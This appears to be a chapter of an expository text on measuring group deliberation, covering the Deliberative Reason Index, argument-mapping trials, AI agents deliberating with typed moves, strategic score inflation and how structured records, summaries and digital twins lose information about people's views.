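### The Deliberative Reason Index

A town might also want to know whether its residents reasoned well together. Political scientists including Simon Niemeyer and Francesco Veri developed the Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) to measure this. It builds on *The Ends of Deliberation* (Niemeyer and Dryzek, 2007), which proposed that deliberation should aim for "meta-consensus", a shared understanding of which considerations matter, even if people still disagree about what to do.

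Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2024), in *How Deliberation Happens*, explain the procedure. Participants privately arrange 20 to 40 statements about the issue from "most agree" to "most disagree", and rank a smaller set of options. For each pair of participants, researchers calculate how strongly their responses to the statements correlate and how strongly their rankings of the options correlate. If two people largely agree on the considerations, they should largely agree on the options too, and if they disagree on one they should disagree on the other to a similar degree. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, gives the formula

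DRI = 1 − 2 × (average over all pairs of |*ρ*_C − *ρ*_P|)

where *ρ*_C is a pair's correlation on considerations and *ρ*_P is their correlation on preferences. Both are Spearman correlations, which compare rank orders and run from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (the same order). With *n* items and no ties, *ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between the two ranks of an item.

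Omar, Dana and Piotr have the same rankings as in the Schulze example. Omar ranks the options Now, Class, Keep, Dana ranks them Class, Keep, Now, and Piotr ranks them Keep, Class, Now. Here is how they order four considerations, where 1 means "most agree". Only Piotr changes his order during the discussion.

| | "Sixteen-year-olds live with the council's decisions" | "A civics class would prepare them" | "They know too little about the council" | "Voting should wait until adulthood" |
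|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omar | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Dana | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Piotr, before | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Piotr, after | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

At first, Piotr gives the same reasons as Dana but wants a different option. She asks why he would keep the voting age at 18 if a class would prepare sixteen-year-olds to vote, and he realises that he mainly objects to anyone voting before adulthood.

| Pair | Options | Considerations before | Gap before | Considerations after | Gap after |
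|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omar and Dana | −0.5 | −0.4 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.1 |
| Omar and Piotr | −1 | −0.4 | 0.6 | −1 | 0 |
| Dana and Piotr | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Average gap | | | 0.4 | | 0.07 |

The DRI rises from 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2 to 0.87, although none of the three participants has changed their ranking of the options. The reasons for their disagreement are now much clearer.

The index can also detect the spurious agreement between Omar and Ruth, who wanted to lower the age for opposite reasons. If they ranked the options identically and the considerations in reverse order, their gap would be 2, the largest possible, and the DRI for the two of them would be −3. (Flechtner gives the lowest possible value as −1, but the formula allows lower ones.)

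But the DRI formula doesn't include the group's decision. If the town lowered the age immediately, which is both Dana's and Piotr's last choice, the DRI would still be 0.87. A town that wants to know whether a result fits its residents' views also needs to measure the distance between them.

The index also depends on which statements are on the list. If nobody had included "Voting should wait until adulthood", Piotr couldn't have shown what his objection was. Researchers usually draw statements from long interviews and media coverage, which takes a lot of work. In *Automatic generation of DRI Statements*, Flechtner (2025) had a language model draft them from news articles for a Swiss citizens' assembly on healthcare costs.

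The evidence from human groups is encouraging. DRI rose in 16 of the 19 forums that Niemeyer and colleagues analysed. In one of them, 12 people discussed whether to upgrade, maintain or close a road through the Daintree rainforest in Australia. Beforehand, they agreed on many considerations but not on what to do. The researchers blame this on misleading political claims about the road. After the discussion, the group's DRI had risen from −0.07 to 0.49. In a study in Uppsala, DRI rose substantially in two groups that deliberated but not in a control group that only answered the survey twice, so repeating the survey probably doesn't explain the gains.

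### The index with AI agents

*The Deliberative Deficit* reports an experiment in which language models replaced the human participants. In each of 1,320 runs, five AI agents discussed one of 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies and answered the survey before and after the discussion. In another 660 runs, they answered it twice without a discussion. The agents ran on models such as GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

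When the agents had detailed instructions on how to deliberate, the DRI rose by about 0.029, compared with 0.099 for people on the same topics. The 95% confidence interval for the agents' increase includes zero. Their DRI rose most on a local question about a bridge and fell on some ethically contested topics, such as begging.

A program that scores discussions for qualities such as justification and respect gave the AI groups an average of 2.94 out of 4 and a comparison group of people 2.98, so its scores alone wouldn't have shown the difference. Flechtner attributes the small gains partly to a lack of disagreement, since the agents started with only about a third of the diversity of views in the human groups. In a pilot with 60 deliberations, personas based on real survey answers raised the diversity above the human level. The DRI still didn't improve, though newer models might do better.

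These results are a reason for caution about letting agents deliberate in people's place, but they don't show how an AI mediator affects human participants' reasoning. Flechtner suggests testing the Habermas Machine with a measure like the DRI, because high ratings for a statement can't show whether participants came to understand one another or the model just found wording they could all accept.

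### When people change their minds

Evaluators who compare a result only with what people wanted at the start count every change of mind as a failure, even though people deliberate partly to change their minds. Flechtner's thesis quotes the political theorist Bernard Manin, who argued in 1987 that legitimacy comes from the process of forming people's will, "that is, deliberation itself", rather than from a predetermined will.

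Suppose a resident first wants a budget of (40, 30, 20, 10). By the end of the deliberation she wants (25, 25, 25, 25), and the group adopts it. The result scores 80 against her first budget and 100 against her second. The score of 100 is fairer if she changed her mind because she learned something that mattered, but not if she gave in to whichever agent wrote the longest messages.

Relying on either record alone could also distort how developers train mediators. Training a mediator to match people's initial views would discourage it from presenting anything new, while training it to match their final views would reward it for talking people into whatever result was easiest to reach.

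The usual response is to measure views before and after deliberation and report both. Anthis and colleagues did this with their participants' own budgets, which moved by an average of 15.4 points in Direct Discussion and 13.9 when an agent took the participant's place. These changes are large compared with the six points that personas gained from being represented, so the choice between earlier and later views could easily determine whether a process looks successful. Some of the movement is probably noise, because few people who divide 100 points among four priorities twice will give the same numbers both times. The study had no group that answered twice without deliberation in between.

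Checking whether an outcome fits a participant's views is harder when an agent represents them. The instructions let agents adjust the position they argued for if a participant's reasons turned out to be wrong, so an agent might support a budget because of arguments that the participant didn't make and might not accept. Only the participant's own later answer can show whether they changed their mind too.

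Even a reliable measure of change doesn't show whether the change was good. Niemeyer and colleagues note that groups can also shift because members push one another towards extremes. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) propose using Deliberative Polls as a standard, because participants read balanced material and hear from people who disagree with them. They had 4,088 Americans chat with one of six language models and measured their views on policy proposals before and after. The proposals, 65 in all, came from four earlier polls. A control group talked with a model about travel.

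After chats about the proposals, average views tended to shift in the same direction as they had in the polls, but the control group showed no such association. However, the gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed in the polls but not after the chats. Hewitt and colleagues warn that similar shifts don't prove that people changed their minds in similar ways, and advise against training models to match the polls. The method also requires an earlier poll on the same question, which a town debating its own voting age is unlikely to have.

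If a record separates beliefs from values, organisers have another way to judge a change in a participant's view. By Dana's recorded values, lowering the age with the class is better than keeping it at 18 only if the class has more than a one-in-three chance of working. She put the chance at 80%, but suppose a trial convinces her that it is only 30% and the town keeps the age at 18. That outcome contradicts her original ranking but fits her original values. If she had instead turned against lowering the age while still giving the class an 80% chance, those values couldn't explain the change. She might have come to care about something new, or she might have given in to pressure, and the organisers would have to ask her which.

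## What structuring costs participants and organisers

The methods described so far would have Dana vote, rank options, score them, estimate a probability and sort statements about her reasons, and she would do some of this twice. This takes time, and some of it requires answers she may not have. Long before language models could help, Shipman and Marshall (1999) warned software designers about such demands in *Formality Considered Harmful*. They studied programs that made people label, link or categorise what they wrote, and identified four problems that led users to resist doing so.

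Most obviously, structuring takes effort. Dana can write her paragraph in two minutes, but to enter it in an argument map she has to decide whether the civics class is a proposal, a condition or an answer to an objection. Some knowledge is also tacit, meaning that people use it without being able to spell it out. Dana may be able to tell which of the kids she coaches would vote sensibly, but not explain how. Forms can also make people commit too early, since someone who is still thinking may have to enter a score from 0 to 10. And a structure that suits one task may be useless for another. A column of votes helps the clerk count supporters, but a teacher planning the class needs to know what sixteen-year-olds don't understand about the council.

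A language model that fills in the fields removes most of the effort of entering data. If the task changes and the organisers have kept the original text, the model can go through it again with a different schema. The model helps less with early commitment. Dana no longer has to pick a number, but the model may pick one for her and record a thought she was only trying out as her position. No model can extract tacit knowledge that nobody wrote down, although a good question may draw some of it out. Somebody also has to check the model's entries for errors, which is less work than filling in the fields by hand but easier to do badly.

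### Argument maps in Naples

People may not structure their arguments even when they can. *The MIT Collaboratorium* (Klein, 2007) points out that writing well-formed arguments takes time and skill and mainly benefits other people later. Most earlier argument-mapping tools therefore relied on a facilitator, who built the map on a shared screen while a team talked. When people built maps online without a facilitator, only about ten worked together on a task.

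Klein designed a system for much larger groups, first called the Collaboratorium and later the Deliberatorium. In December 2007, he and two colleagues at the University of Naples tested it with a discussion of the future of biofuels in Italy. MIT Sloan Management Review's *A New Way to Collaborate* reports that the trial involved 220 graduate engineering students and lasted three weeks.

*The MIT Deliberatorium* (Klein, 2011) describes a map in which every post had to be an issue (a question), an idea (a possible answer), or an argument for or against an idea or another argument. Participants had to break their thoughts into single points, search the map for where each one belonged, and enter it there. If someone had already made a point, participants were to improve the existing post instead of adding a new one.

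Dana would have to split her paragraph into at least three posts. The first would be her idea, "Lower the voting age to 16 once the schools teach civics". The second, "Most sixteen-year-olds couldn't tell you what the council does", would go under Omar's idea of lowering the age at once, as an argument against it. The third, "A proper class would fix that", would go under her own idea, as an argument for it. Before posting each one, she would have to search to see whether someone had already posted it.

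In *Mediating debate through on-line large-scale argumentation*, Iandoli and Zollo (2010) describe the result as the largest single online argument map they know of, with around 5,000 posts from a community of 160. Klein counts about 3,000 posts and 2,000 comments, so the 5,000 probably includes comments. Moderators had to certify a post before ordinary readers could see it, and they had certified about 1,900. About two thirds needed no changes first. If that share covers only the certified posts, as seems likely, then about 42% of Klein's 3,000 posts were certified without changes.

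The students improved, with corrections per certified post falling by 35% after the first weeks. Klein concluded that splitting and labelling posts is easy but that finding the right place for them is "a skilled art". He estimated that a map needs one moderator for every 20 active authors, so a town with 1,000 active authors would need 50 moderators. The same team had earlier estimated 5% to 10% of active users, which would be 50 to 100 moderators for that town.

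The students covered the debate quickly and, in the researchers' judgement, very thoroughly. But they talked a lot outside the map, and Iandoli and Zollo suggest that the format may have inhibited ordinary conversation. The students may have thought that taking part would affect their grades, which would have given them a reason to do the work that most residents wouldn't have. The published results from Naples include no comparison with a forum, so they can't show that the structure was worth the effort.

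A later trial did make that comparison, with more than 400 members of the Italian Democratic Party discussing reform of the electoral law (Klein, Spada and Calabretta, *Enabling Deliberations in a Political Party Using Large-Scale Argumentation*). *Supporting Argumentation in Online Political Debate* (Iandoli, Quinto and colleagues, 2018), which appears to analyse the same trial, found that the forum produced more activity and more ideas than the map, and that its users had a better opinion of the collaboration. The map reduced self-referential arguments and encouraged people to view and rate one another's posts.

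The evidence on activity is mixed. *Supporting large groups in e-deliberation through online argumentation platforms*, by Spada, Klein and colleagues, reports that the format made no significant difference to how active people were or how many stayed. Together, the reports suggest that a forum is at least as good as an argument map for collecting ideas, and that a map is more useful once people need to weigh them.

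Leaving contributions unstructured also creates work for organisers, but it comes later, when they have to sort what they receive. Klein describes a Google project that invited the public to submit ideas and received 150,000. Sorting them took 3,000 volunteers and nine extra months. A language model could now do much of that sorting, and could probably also place most posts in an argument map. That would remove a large part of the moderators' work, which was the main burden in Naples.

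### What typed moves cost AI agents

Structure also takes computing time when machines have to follow it. Prakash (2026), in *From Debate to Deliberation*, measured this with groups of four AI agents and no human participants. One agent framed the problem, one looked for new options, one challenged proposals and one combined them. The agents had to label their contributions using 14 types of move, such as "propose", "challenge" and "bridge", and add a stance and a purpose. A program rejected invalid moves and made the agent try again. At the end, the agents scored the remaining options. In 51% of sessions, they hadn't converged after a set number of rounds, so a fallback rule picked the winner.

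A different language model graded the results of 45 tasks on a scale from 1 to 10. The agents with typed moves averaged 8.24, compared with 7.75 for four agents that debated freely. This difference of 0.49 was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −0.10 to +1.12). On the 40 tasks that weren't routine, the agents with typed moves scored 0.95 higher, which was significant.

| Type of task | Number | Typed moves | Free debate | Difference |
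|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software architecture | 10 | 8.13 | 5.78 | +2.35 |
| Policy analysis | 10 | 8.55 | 8.03 | +0.52 |
| New evidence arrives late | 5 | 9.24 | 8.45 | +0.79 |
| Risk analysis | 5 | 8.48 | 7.83 | +0.65 |
| Information split between perspectives | 5 | 9.56 | 9.03 | +0.53 |
| Reasonable people disagree | 5 | 8.15 | 8.24 | −0.09 |
| Routine decisions | 5 | 5.39 | 8.58 | −3.19 |

More than 60% of the gain on non-routine tasks came from software architecture, where free debate did unusually badly. Without the ten architecture tasks, the average gain would be about 0.49. Typed moves brought no improvement on the tasks where reasonable people disagree, which are probably the closest to a town's dispute over the voting age. They did serious harm on routine decisions. Prakash found that the agents invented tensions in problems that had clear answers.

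The structured process, in which agents made typed moves, used an average of 237,565 tokens per task (tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes). That is about 25 times as many as free debate, which used 9,458, and 62 times as many as a single agent working alone, which used 3,809. The single agent scored highest of the three, at 8.84.

It isn't clear that the labels contributed anything. When Prakash let the agents write free text but kept the stages, they averaged 8.32 on 25 tasks, which was not significantly different from the full system's score. Removing the agents' roles or the final decision procedure didn't significantly change the score either. These tests were too small to show which part helped, and the averages being compared came from different sets of tasks.

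The structured process produced a minority report for 98% of tasks and always listed conditions for reopening the decision, while the other methods produced neither. Prakash argues that this record can justify the extra resources when people have to account for a decision. But the experiment doesn't show whether the debating agents would have written an equally good minority report if asked for one.

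### Who writes the schema

Structure can disadvantage people whose views don't fit it. If the clerk opens an argument map with the issue "Should the voting age be 16 or 18?", a resident who would rather have a youth council has nowhere to put that idea, and a moderator could fairly reject it as off topic. If the clerk had asked "How should the town hear from young people?", the resident could have added the youth council as an idea. Klein's rules require moderators to stay neutral about content, but that doesn't remove the limits set by the clerk's question.

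Rules about what makes a good contribution also favour some people over others. In Prakash's system, a late proposal can enter the discussion only if it is clearly different from the others, plausibly better and linked to evidence. That may be a sensible way to stop AI agents from generating options indefinitely. If a town used this rule, somebody would have to decide whether Dana's experience as a coach counts as evidence, and residents who write reports for a living would meet the standard more easily.

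Even when everyone agrees on the scores, whoever sets the weights in the schema can determine the result. Suppose the town compares two plans for a youth centre, and all residents give plan A an 8 for cost and a 4 for access, and plan B a 5 and a 6. If the two criteria have equal weight, A wins by 6 to 5.5. If access has a weight of 0.7 and cost 0.3, B wins by 5.7 to 5.2.

When a language model drafts the schema, this power passes to whoever writes the model's instructions and edits the list of fields. Participants can take back some of it by adding their own entries, such as statements on Polis or new issues in the Deliberatorium, but somebody still chooses the opening question.

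### Exaggerated scores

Residents who know how a program will use their answers have a reason to distort them. Suppose three residents each rate two possible uses of a small grant on a scale from 0 to 10, and the town picks the use with the higher total.

| | Bus shelter | Street lights |
|---|---|---|
| Omar | 7 | 4 |
| Ruth | 6 | 4 |
| Lena | 4 | 7 |
| Total | **17** | 15 |
| Total if Lena gives street lights a 10 | 17 | **18** |

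Lena gets her way against the other two by inflating one score by three points. If Omar and Ruth realise that exaggerating works, all three will give 10 to their favourite and 0 to the other option. The shelter then wins 20–10, which is a two-to-one vote multiplied by ten. The scores no longer show how strongly anyone feels, although that was the reason for collecting them. Until everyone exaggerates, residents who answer honestly have less influence than those who don't.

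Asking people how sure they are can make this worse. Prakash's formula multiplies each agent's score by the confidence and evidence strength the agent reports. If a town used it, Lena could double her weight by reporting a confidence of 1 instead of 0.5.

Inflating all of one's scores doesn't help under the Nash bargaining solution, but people can still lie about their priorities. If the fee in Ana and Ben's pool example can be anything from low to high, with points in proportion, Ana's honest scores lead to early hours and the highest fee, worth 80 to her and 70 to Ben. If she claims that low fees are worth 60 points to her and early hours only 40, the hours stay early but the fee falls by a sixth of the range. Ana really gets 83 and Ben gets 58. If she claims 80 for low fees, the result is late hours and she really gets only 14. Lying can help under this rule, but it is risky for someone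 who doesn't know the other side's scores.

Honest predictions are easier to encourage than honest ratings because people can compare predictions with what happens. Suppose the town keeps a public record of residents' forecasts and gives each forecast a penalty equal to the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the class works and 0 if it doesn't. If Dana thinks the chance is 0.8 and says so, her expected penalty is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. If she says 1, it rises to 0.20. The penalty encourages her to be honest only if she cares more about her record than about swaying the decision. The same method wouldn't work for Lena's rating of street lights, because no later event could show whether they were really worth a 7 to her.

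The practical damage from exaggeration is harder to estimate. Anthis and colleagues' agents gained no advantage by exaggerating rather than stating true percentages, but a language model wrote the budgets after reading a discussion, and a sum of scores is much easier to game.

### When questions help people make up their minds

The effort of answering a question can be useful, because part of it is thinking about the question. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested whether answering questions before a discussion improves it. Their randomised experiment had 1,173 US participants in 391 groups of three. Each group spent ten minutes discussing one of three policies by text chat: ending federal funding for public broadcasters, requiring people to work or study to keep Medicaid health coverage, or letting the police use live facial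 recognition in public.

Before the discussion, participants read a short factual briefing and rated their agreement with the policy from 1 to 7. They then spent seven minutes on one of three activities. Some talked with a chatbot that helped them explain their view, separate what they knew from what they were assuming, and consider how an opponent might reason. Others worked alone, writing answers to fixed questions on the same three topics. The rest watched an unrelated video. The chatbot had instructions to stay neutral, to reply in two or three sentences, and to avoid turning the conversation into an interview or questionnaire.

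The researchers rated each discussion on the Discourse Quality Index, which political scientists use to measure how well people justify their claims, respect others' arguments and look for common ground. Groups that talked with the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than groups that watched the video, and 0.27 higher than groups that answered the written questions. The written questions brought no detectable gain over the video. The chatbot's benefit was larger in groups that started divided (0.38 standard deviations over the video), and the researchers found none in groups whose members all leaned the same way.

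These effects are modest, and the messages were scored by Gemma 4, the same language model that ran the chatbot, so participants may have picked up ways of writing that it rates highly. Its total scores had a correlation of 0.70 with human ratings on a sample of 108 messages. The scores are therefore unlikely to be arbitrary, but the sample was too small to confirm the effect independently.

The chatbot affected when people changed their views more than how much they changed them. During the seven minutes, 30.1% of chatbot users changed their rating, compared with 23.0% of those who wrote answers and 17.4% of those who watched the video. The video group then moved more during the discussion. Overall, ratings moved by an average of 0.73 points in the chatbot group, 0.76 in the writing group and 0.79 in the video group, and the differences were not significant. Li and colleagues take this as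 a sign that the chatbot didn't systematically steer people, but they warn that a chatbot designed to be neutral could still do so on other topics.

The study is evidence for conversation rather than forms. The fixed questions left people less sure that they understood the policy and slightly more extreme in their views than the video did. The chatbot filled in no fields, so the study doesn't show that structured records help people think.

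The chatbot study bears on Shipman and Marshall's worry about early commitment. All participants entered a numerical rating before they reflected, and almost a third of those who used the chatbot changed it within minutes, so an early rating need not bind people if the system asks again. The study can't show whether entering the first rating made people more reluctant to change it, because every group entered one.

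Seven minutes each for 1,000 residents adds up to about 117 hours. A town might make better use of that time if a mediator, with residents' permission, also used the conversations to fill in their records. Dana could then work out what she thinks about the class before anyone asks her for a number. But residents who know that a program will extract their preferences from the chat may be less willing to think aloud in it.

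## What is lost when text becomes data

Any record a mediator makes of Dana's words will leave some out. Most omissions won't matter, such as the fact that she called the class "proper". An omission matters if the missing words would have helped predict her answer to a later question, such as what she wants if the schools can't offer the class. One way to measure translation loss, then, is to compare how well a structured record and people's own words predict their later judgments.

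### Measuring the loss in bits

Suppose 100 residents each write a paragraph about the voting age, and the clerk codes 60 as "support" and 40 as "oppose". Like Dana, half of the 60 supporters would lower the age only if the schools teach civics. The schools then announce that they can't offer the class, and the town asks everyone whether to lower the age without it.

| Clerk's code | Answer yes | Answer no |
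|---|---|---|
| Support | 30 | 30 |
| Oppose | 0 | 40 |

Entropy, the measure of uncertainty from the section on extraction, shows how much there is to predict. For someone who knows only that 30 of the 100 will say yes, the uncertainty about each person's answer is

−0.3 log₂ 0.3 − 0.7 log₂ 0.7 = 0.88 bits

Reading the paragraphs removes all 0.88 bits of uncertainty, because each one shows whether the writer's support depends on the class. The clerk's code removes the uncertainty for the 40 opponents but leaves 1 bit for each of the 60 supporters, whose support is equally likely to depend on the class or not. The average remaining uncertainty, which is the translation loss, is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.60 bits. The code therefore carries 0.88 − 0.60 = 0.28 bits, about a third of what the text carries.

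The 0.28 bits are the mutual information between the code and the answer, the average amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. This amount depends on the question. If the town had asked about lowering the age with the class, all 60 supporters would have said yes and all 40 opponents no, and the code would have lost nothing. Organisers who choose a schema are therefore guessing which questions will come up later.

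Counting correct guesses is a simpler but cruder measure. Someone with the clerk's codes would guess "no" for the opponents and could do no better than chance for the supporters, which would give 70 correct guesses. Someone with no records could also get 70 by guessing "no" for everyone. By this measure the codes add nothing, although they identify 40 people whose answers are certain. Most experiments on the subject report accuracy, so they may miss some of the information in a record.

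### Written profiles and raw examples

In practice, nobody knows the true probabilities, so researchers estimate them with a language model. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, had a model give a probability to each possible answer, and scored it by −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the person's actual answer. With logarithms to base 2, the penalty is 1 bit if *p* is 0.5 and 0.32 bits if *p* is 0.8. The information in a record is then

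average penalty without the record − average penalty with the record

for people whose answers the model did not train on. This is usable information, meaning what a given model can get out of a record. If the model can't make sense of "only if", Dana's condition counts as absent even when her whole paragraph is in front of it.

Sorensen and colleagues started with people's ratings, such as whether they found a conversation toxic. Gemini 1.5 Pro read some of each person's ratings and wrote a short profile of the values behind them, with phrases such as "High tolerance for offensive language". A smaller model then predicted the person's other ratings using the profile, the raw examples, demographic details or no information about the person. The researchers fine-tuned this model separately for each case to make the comparison fair.

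On the four large datasets, the profiles kept more than 70% of the usable information in the raw examples. Demographics generally added little, except on a US opinion survey, where they included political affiliation and predicted answers better than the profiles did.

Much cruder records sometimes worked well. When the researchers sorted everyone into two groups and gave each group a single profile, the profiles kept 60% of the usable information on toxicity and 51% on the opinion survey. For hate speech and moral judgments, profiles kept much less, even with several groups. If a town really does split into two camps, recording only which camp each person is in may therefore lose little information.

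These percentages don't transfer directly to Dana's paragraph. The model was turning ratings into text, which is the reverse of the clerk's task. In the dataset of moral judgments, each "rater" was a value, right or duty rather than a person. The researchers also tried ratings from the Habermas Machine study, which are closer to deliberation, but 3,100 ratings from 259 people were too few for a clear result. Profiles are also guesses, because different values can lead to the same ratings, though a person can at least read a profile and object to it.

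### Interviews and surveys

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) compares open-ended interviews with fixed questions. An AI interviewer talked with 1,052 US adults for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on society. The researchers gave each transcript, 6,491 words on average, to a language model and told it to answer as that person would.

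"Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People" tested whether a language model given a person's interview transcript could predict their answers to 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The model matched participants' answers 69% of the time. Participants matched their own answers 81% of the time when they retook the survey two weeks later, so the model was 85% as accurate as the participants themselves. In a smaller test with 100 participants, a model given their answers to other survey questions, personality items and economic games instead of the interview was only 76% as accurate as the participants. The paper concluded that interviews were more effective than surveys.

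That conclusion hasn't held up. In a 2026 revision of the paper, the researchers used Claude Opus 5.5 and compared the two sources for all participants.

| What the model was given | Matching answers |
|---|---|
| Interview transcript | 69.4% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| Both | **72.8%** |
| Bullet-point summary of the interview | 68.7% |
| Transcript with 80% removed at random | 67.1% |
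| Participants' own answers, two weeks apart | 79.5% |

Fixed survey answers were as informative as two-hour interviews, but about partly different things. Interviews better predicted answers about work, religion and well-being, while survey answers better predicted attitudes. This explains why combining them helped, and it means that a town with only one of the two would lose information.

The bullet points kept the facts of the interview but dropped the speaker's way of talking, with a loss of only 0.7 percentage points, so most of the useful content survived. Some of that content was indirect. For example, if a participant mentions being a student, a model can guess that they don't have a supervisor at work. The researchers estimate that the interviews directly answered about one in ten survey questions and gave a basis for inferring the answers to roughly another four in ten. A schema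 designed in advance would probably have no field for most of these clues.

Sometimes most of the detail about a person can be discarded with little or no loss of predictive accuracy. In the same study, neither interviews nor surveys helped the model predict what people did in economic games with real money. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports a similar result for digital twins, which are language models set up to answer as particular people would. Twins given extensive survey data about a person had an accuracy of 0.748, compared with 0.746 for those given only demographics and 0.629 for random answers.

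A richer conversation doesn't necessarily help either. In *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 293 homeowners either to discuss windows and doors with an AI interviewer that asked follow-up questions or to answer fixed open questions aloud. The AI interviews were longer, broader and deeper, but digital twins built from them predicted people's reactions to real advertisements and mailers no better than twins built from answers to the fixed questions. Both predicted reactions better than demographics did. The twins tended to go wrong when a task was far from what the interview had covered, and when they reasoned more deliberately than the people they represented. Adding a participant's response to one similar task improved the predictions of ratings.

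A town that wants to know what residents would do without a civics class should probably ask them that directly, not just encourage them to write more. But the evidence for this is indirect, because these experiments test predictions of survey answers, ratings and reactions to advertising. They can't show how much worse a group's decision would be without the residents' reasons.

### Minority opinions in summaries

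Opinions kept as text can still lose information when someone summarises them. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tests how well language models summarise large numbers of opinions. The researchers asked 300 Americans for their opinions on each of ten questions, and five models produced 750 summaries of the answers. Another 4,500 people each wrote an opinion on one of the questions, then rated a summary from 1 to 5 on how well it represented that opinion, how informative and neutral it was, and how suitable it was for making policy.

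The raters judged whether summaries of other people's opinions accommodated their own, which were not among those summarized. The researchers used the ratings to train a small model, DeliberationJudge, to predict how a person with a given opinion would rate a summary. Its predictions had an average correlation of about 0.48 with real ratings, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose model tested. A town should therefore be wary of asking an ordinary chatbot whether its summary is fair.

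DeliberationJudge then scored summaries from 18 models. Quality improved as the models received more opinions, up to about 100, and then levelled off.

To study minorities, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, tariffs and how AI is changing people's lives. They also asked each participant whether their opinion differed from that of most people in the country. Every model's summaries represented the self-described minority less well, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI on DeliberationJudge's 0-to-1 scale. The human raters' 1-to-5 scale covers only the middle half of that range, so 0.08 is about two thirds of a point on the raters' scale.

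The researchers also used embeddings to find a second kind of minority, people whose opinions were unusual for their topic or side. One such person thought tariffs were good because they restart conversations about race. Summaries from most models represented these opinions less well too, with average gaps of 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. Randomly chosen groups of the same size had gaps of only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size doesn't explain the result. Fewer than one in ten people in either minority were also in the other. Many who felt outnumbered had fairly common opinions but expressed them hesitantly, for example by saying they weren't sure and needed more data.

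People rated the summaries used to train DeliberationJudge, but the scores for the minorities came from DeliberationJudge itself, which weakens this evidence. DeliberationJudge might give lower scores to hesitant or unusual texts whatever the summary contains, and comparing randomly chosen groups wouldn't reveal that. Having the 1,000 participants rate the summaries would reveal it.

The Habermas Machine's statements did not seem to neglect minorities, but one dissenter in a group of five who can criticise the draft is much harder to overlook than 100 dissenters among 1,000.

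### Opinions written from memory

Views can also lose their individuality when a model has to fill in what a record leaves out. On the *Habermolt* platform, an AI agent interviews its user and chooses what to save in a free-text memory. When a new deliberation opens, the agent can write an opinion from this memory without asking the user anything. If the user instead tells it to take part, it first interviews them about the topic.

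The platform's designers measured the similarity of opinions within each deliberation using the cosine similarity of their embeddings. The average was 0.745 for the 766 opinions that agents wrote from memory and 0.649 for the 33 that followed an interview on the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". Almost all of those agents had a substantial memory of their user, but it may have contained little about that topic. The designers suspect that these opinions reflected the model's default view rather than the users' views.

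Opinions from agents with more stored text weren't more distinctive. If anything, they were slightly more similar to the others (a rank correlation of 0.15). Agents that users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, produced opinions as similar as those of the platform's own agents, with a similarity of 0.747.

Interviews on the topic seem to have restored some of the lost diversity, but there were only 33 opinions, and users who make time for an interview may already have more distinctive views. Cosine similarity also counts shared wording, which can distort comparisons of preferences. Nobody knows how diverse the opinions would have been if all the users had written their own, so the comparison can't show the total loss.

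Users could have corrected their agents, since the platform lets them edit everything and emails them weekly about something their agent did. But only 8 of the 91 users whose platform-hosted agents had submitted an opinion ever revised one.

Details can disappear again when the platform combines opinions. Its agents propose group statements and rank them, and the Schulze method picks the winner. The designers compared this with nine other methods in ten deliberations. Two language models judged the platform's method the best at representing the agents, but rated its statements only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for usability as policy. Statements from a single prompt that asked for specifics scored 3.9 and 2.9, but represented the agents less well. A statement that names who must act, and by when, gives more people something to reject. "Young people should have a say once they are prepared" might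 suit nearly everyone in Dana's town, but it leaves out the age, the class and who has to provide it.

### Why every format loses something

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that any way of representing preferences involves a tension between expressivity, structure and tractability. An expressive format can record whatever a person might want. A structured one limits the possibilities enough that much can be inferred about a person's preferences from little evidence. A tractable one is small enough to store and simple enough to compute with.

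Suppose the town has to decide ten yes-or-no issues, which makes 1,024 possible packages.

| Format | Entries per resident | Can it hold Dana's condition? |
|---|---|---|
| A score for each issue | 10 | No |
| A score for each package | 1,024 | Yes |
| A comparison of every pair of packages | 523,776 | Yes |

A program can evaluate every package from ten scores. With 1,024 separate scores, it can represent any combination of wishes, but if Dana scores only 500 packages, it can't infer anything about the other 524 unless it assumes some pattern. The list of comparisons is the most faithful of the three and the least practical. It also doesn't help if an eleventh issue comes up.

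A format without structure also has the problem Armstrong and Mindermann describe, that absurd explanations can fit behaviour as well as sensible ones. In Tan and colleagues' example, someone buys ten apples and then two oranges. A utility function that can take any form might score that exact sequence 1 and every other sequence 0, which is no help in predicting what the person will buy on the next trip.

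Adding structure makes some wishes impossible to express. Many AI systems score each step of a plan separately and add up the scores. A resident might want the library to stay open this year only because the council promised it last year. A program that scores each year's budget by its contents can't represent that reason unless its designers included past promises in the description of each year.

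#### Preferences that no number fits

Scores also fail when a person has no preference to record. Tan and colleagues describe someone choosing between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to one with material security but no political freedom. The options may be good and bad in such different ways that the person can't say which is better. Philosophers call values with no common scale incommensurable. Here, they leave the person with a preferential gap, which means the person neither prefers one option nor finds them equally good.

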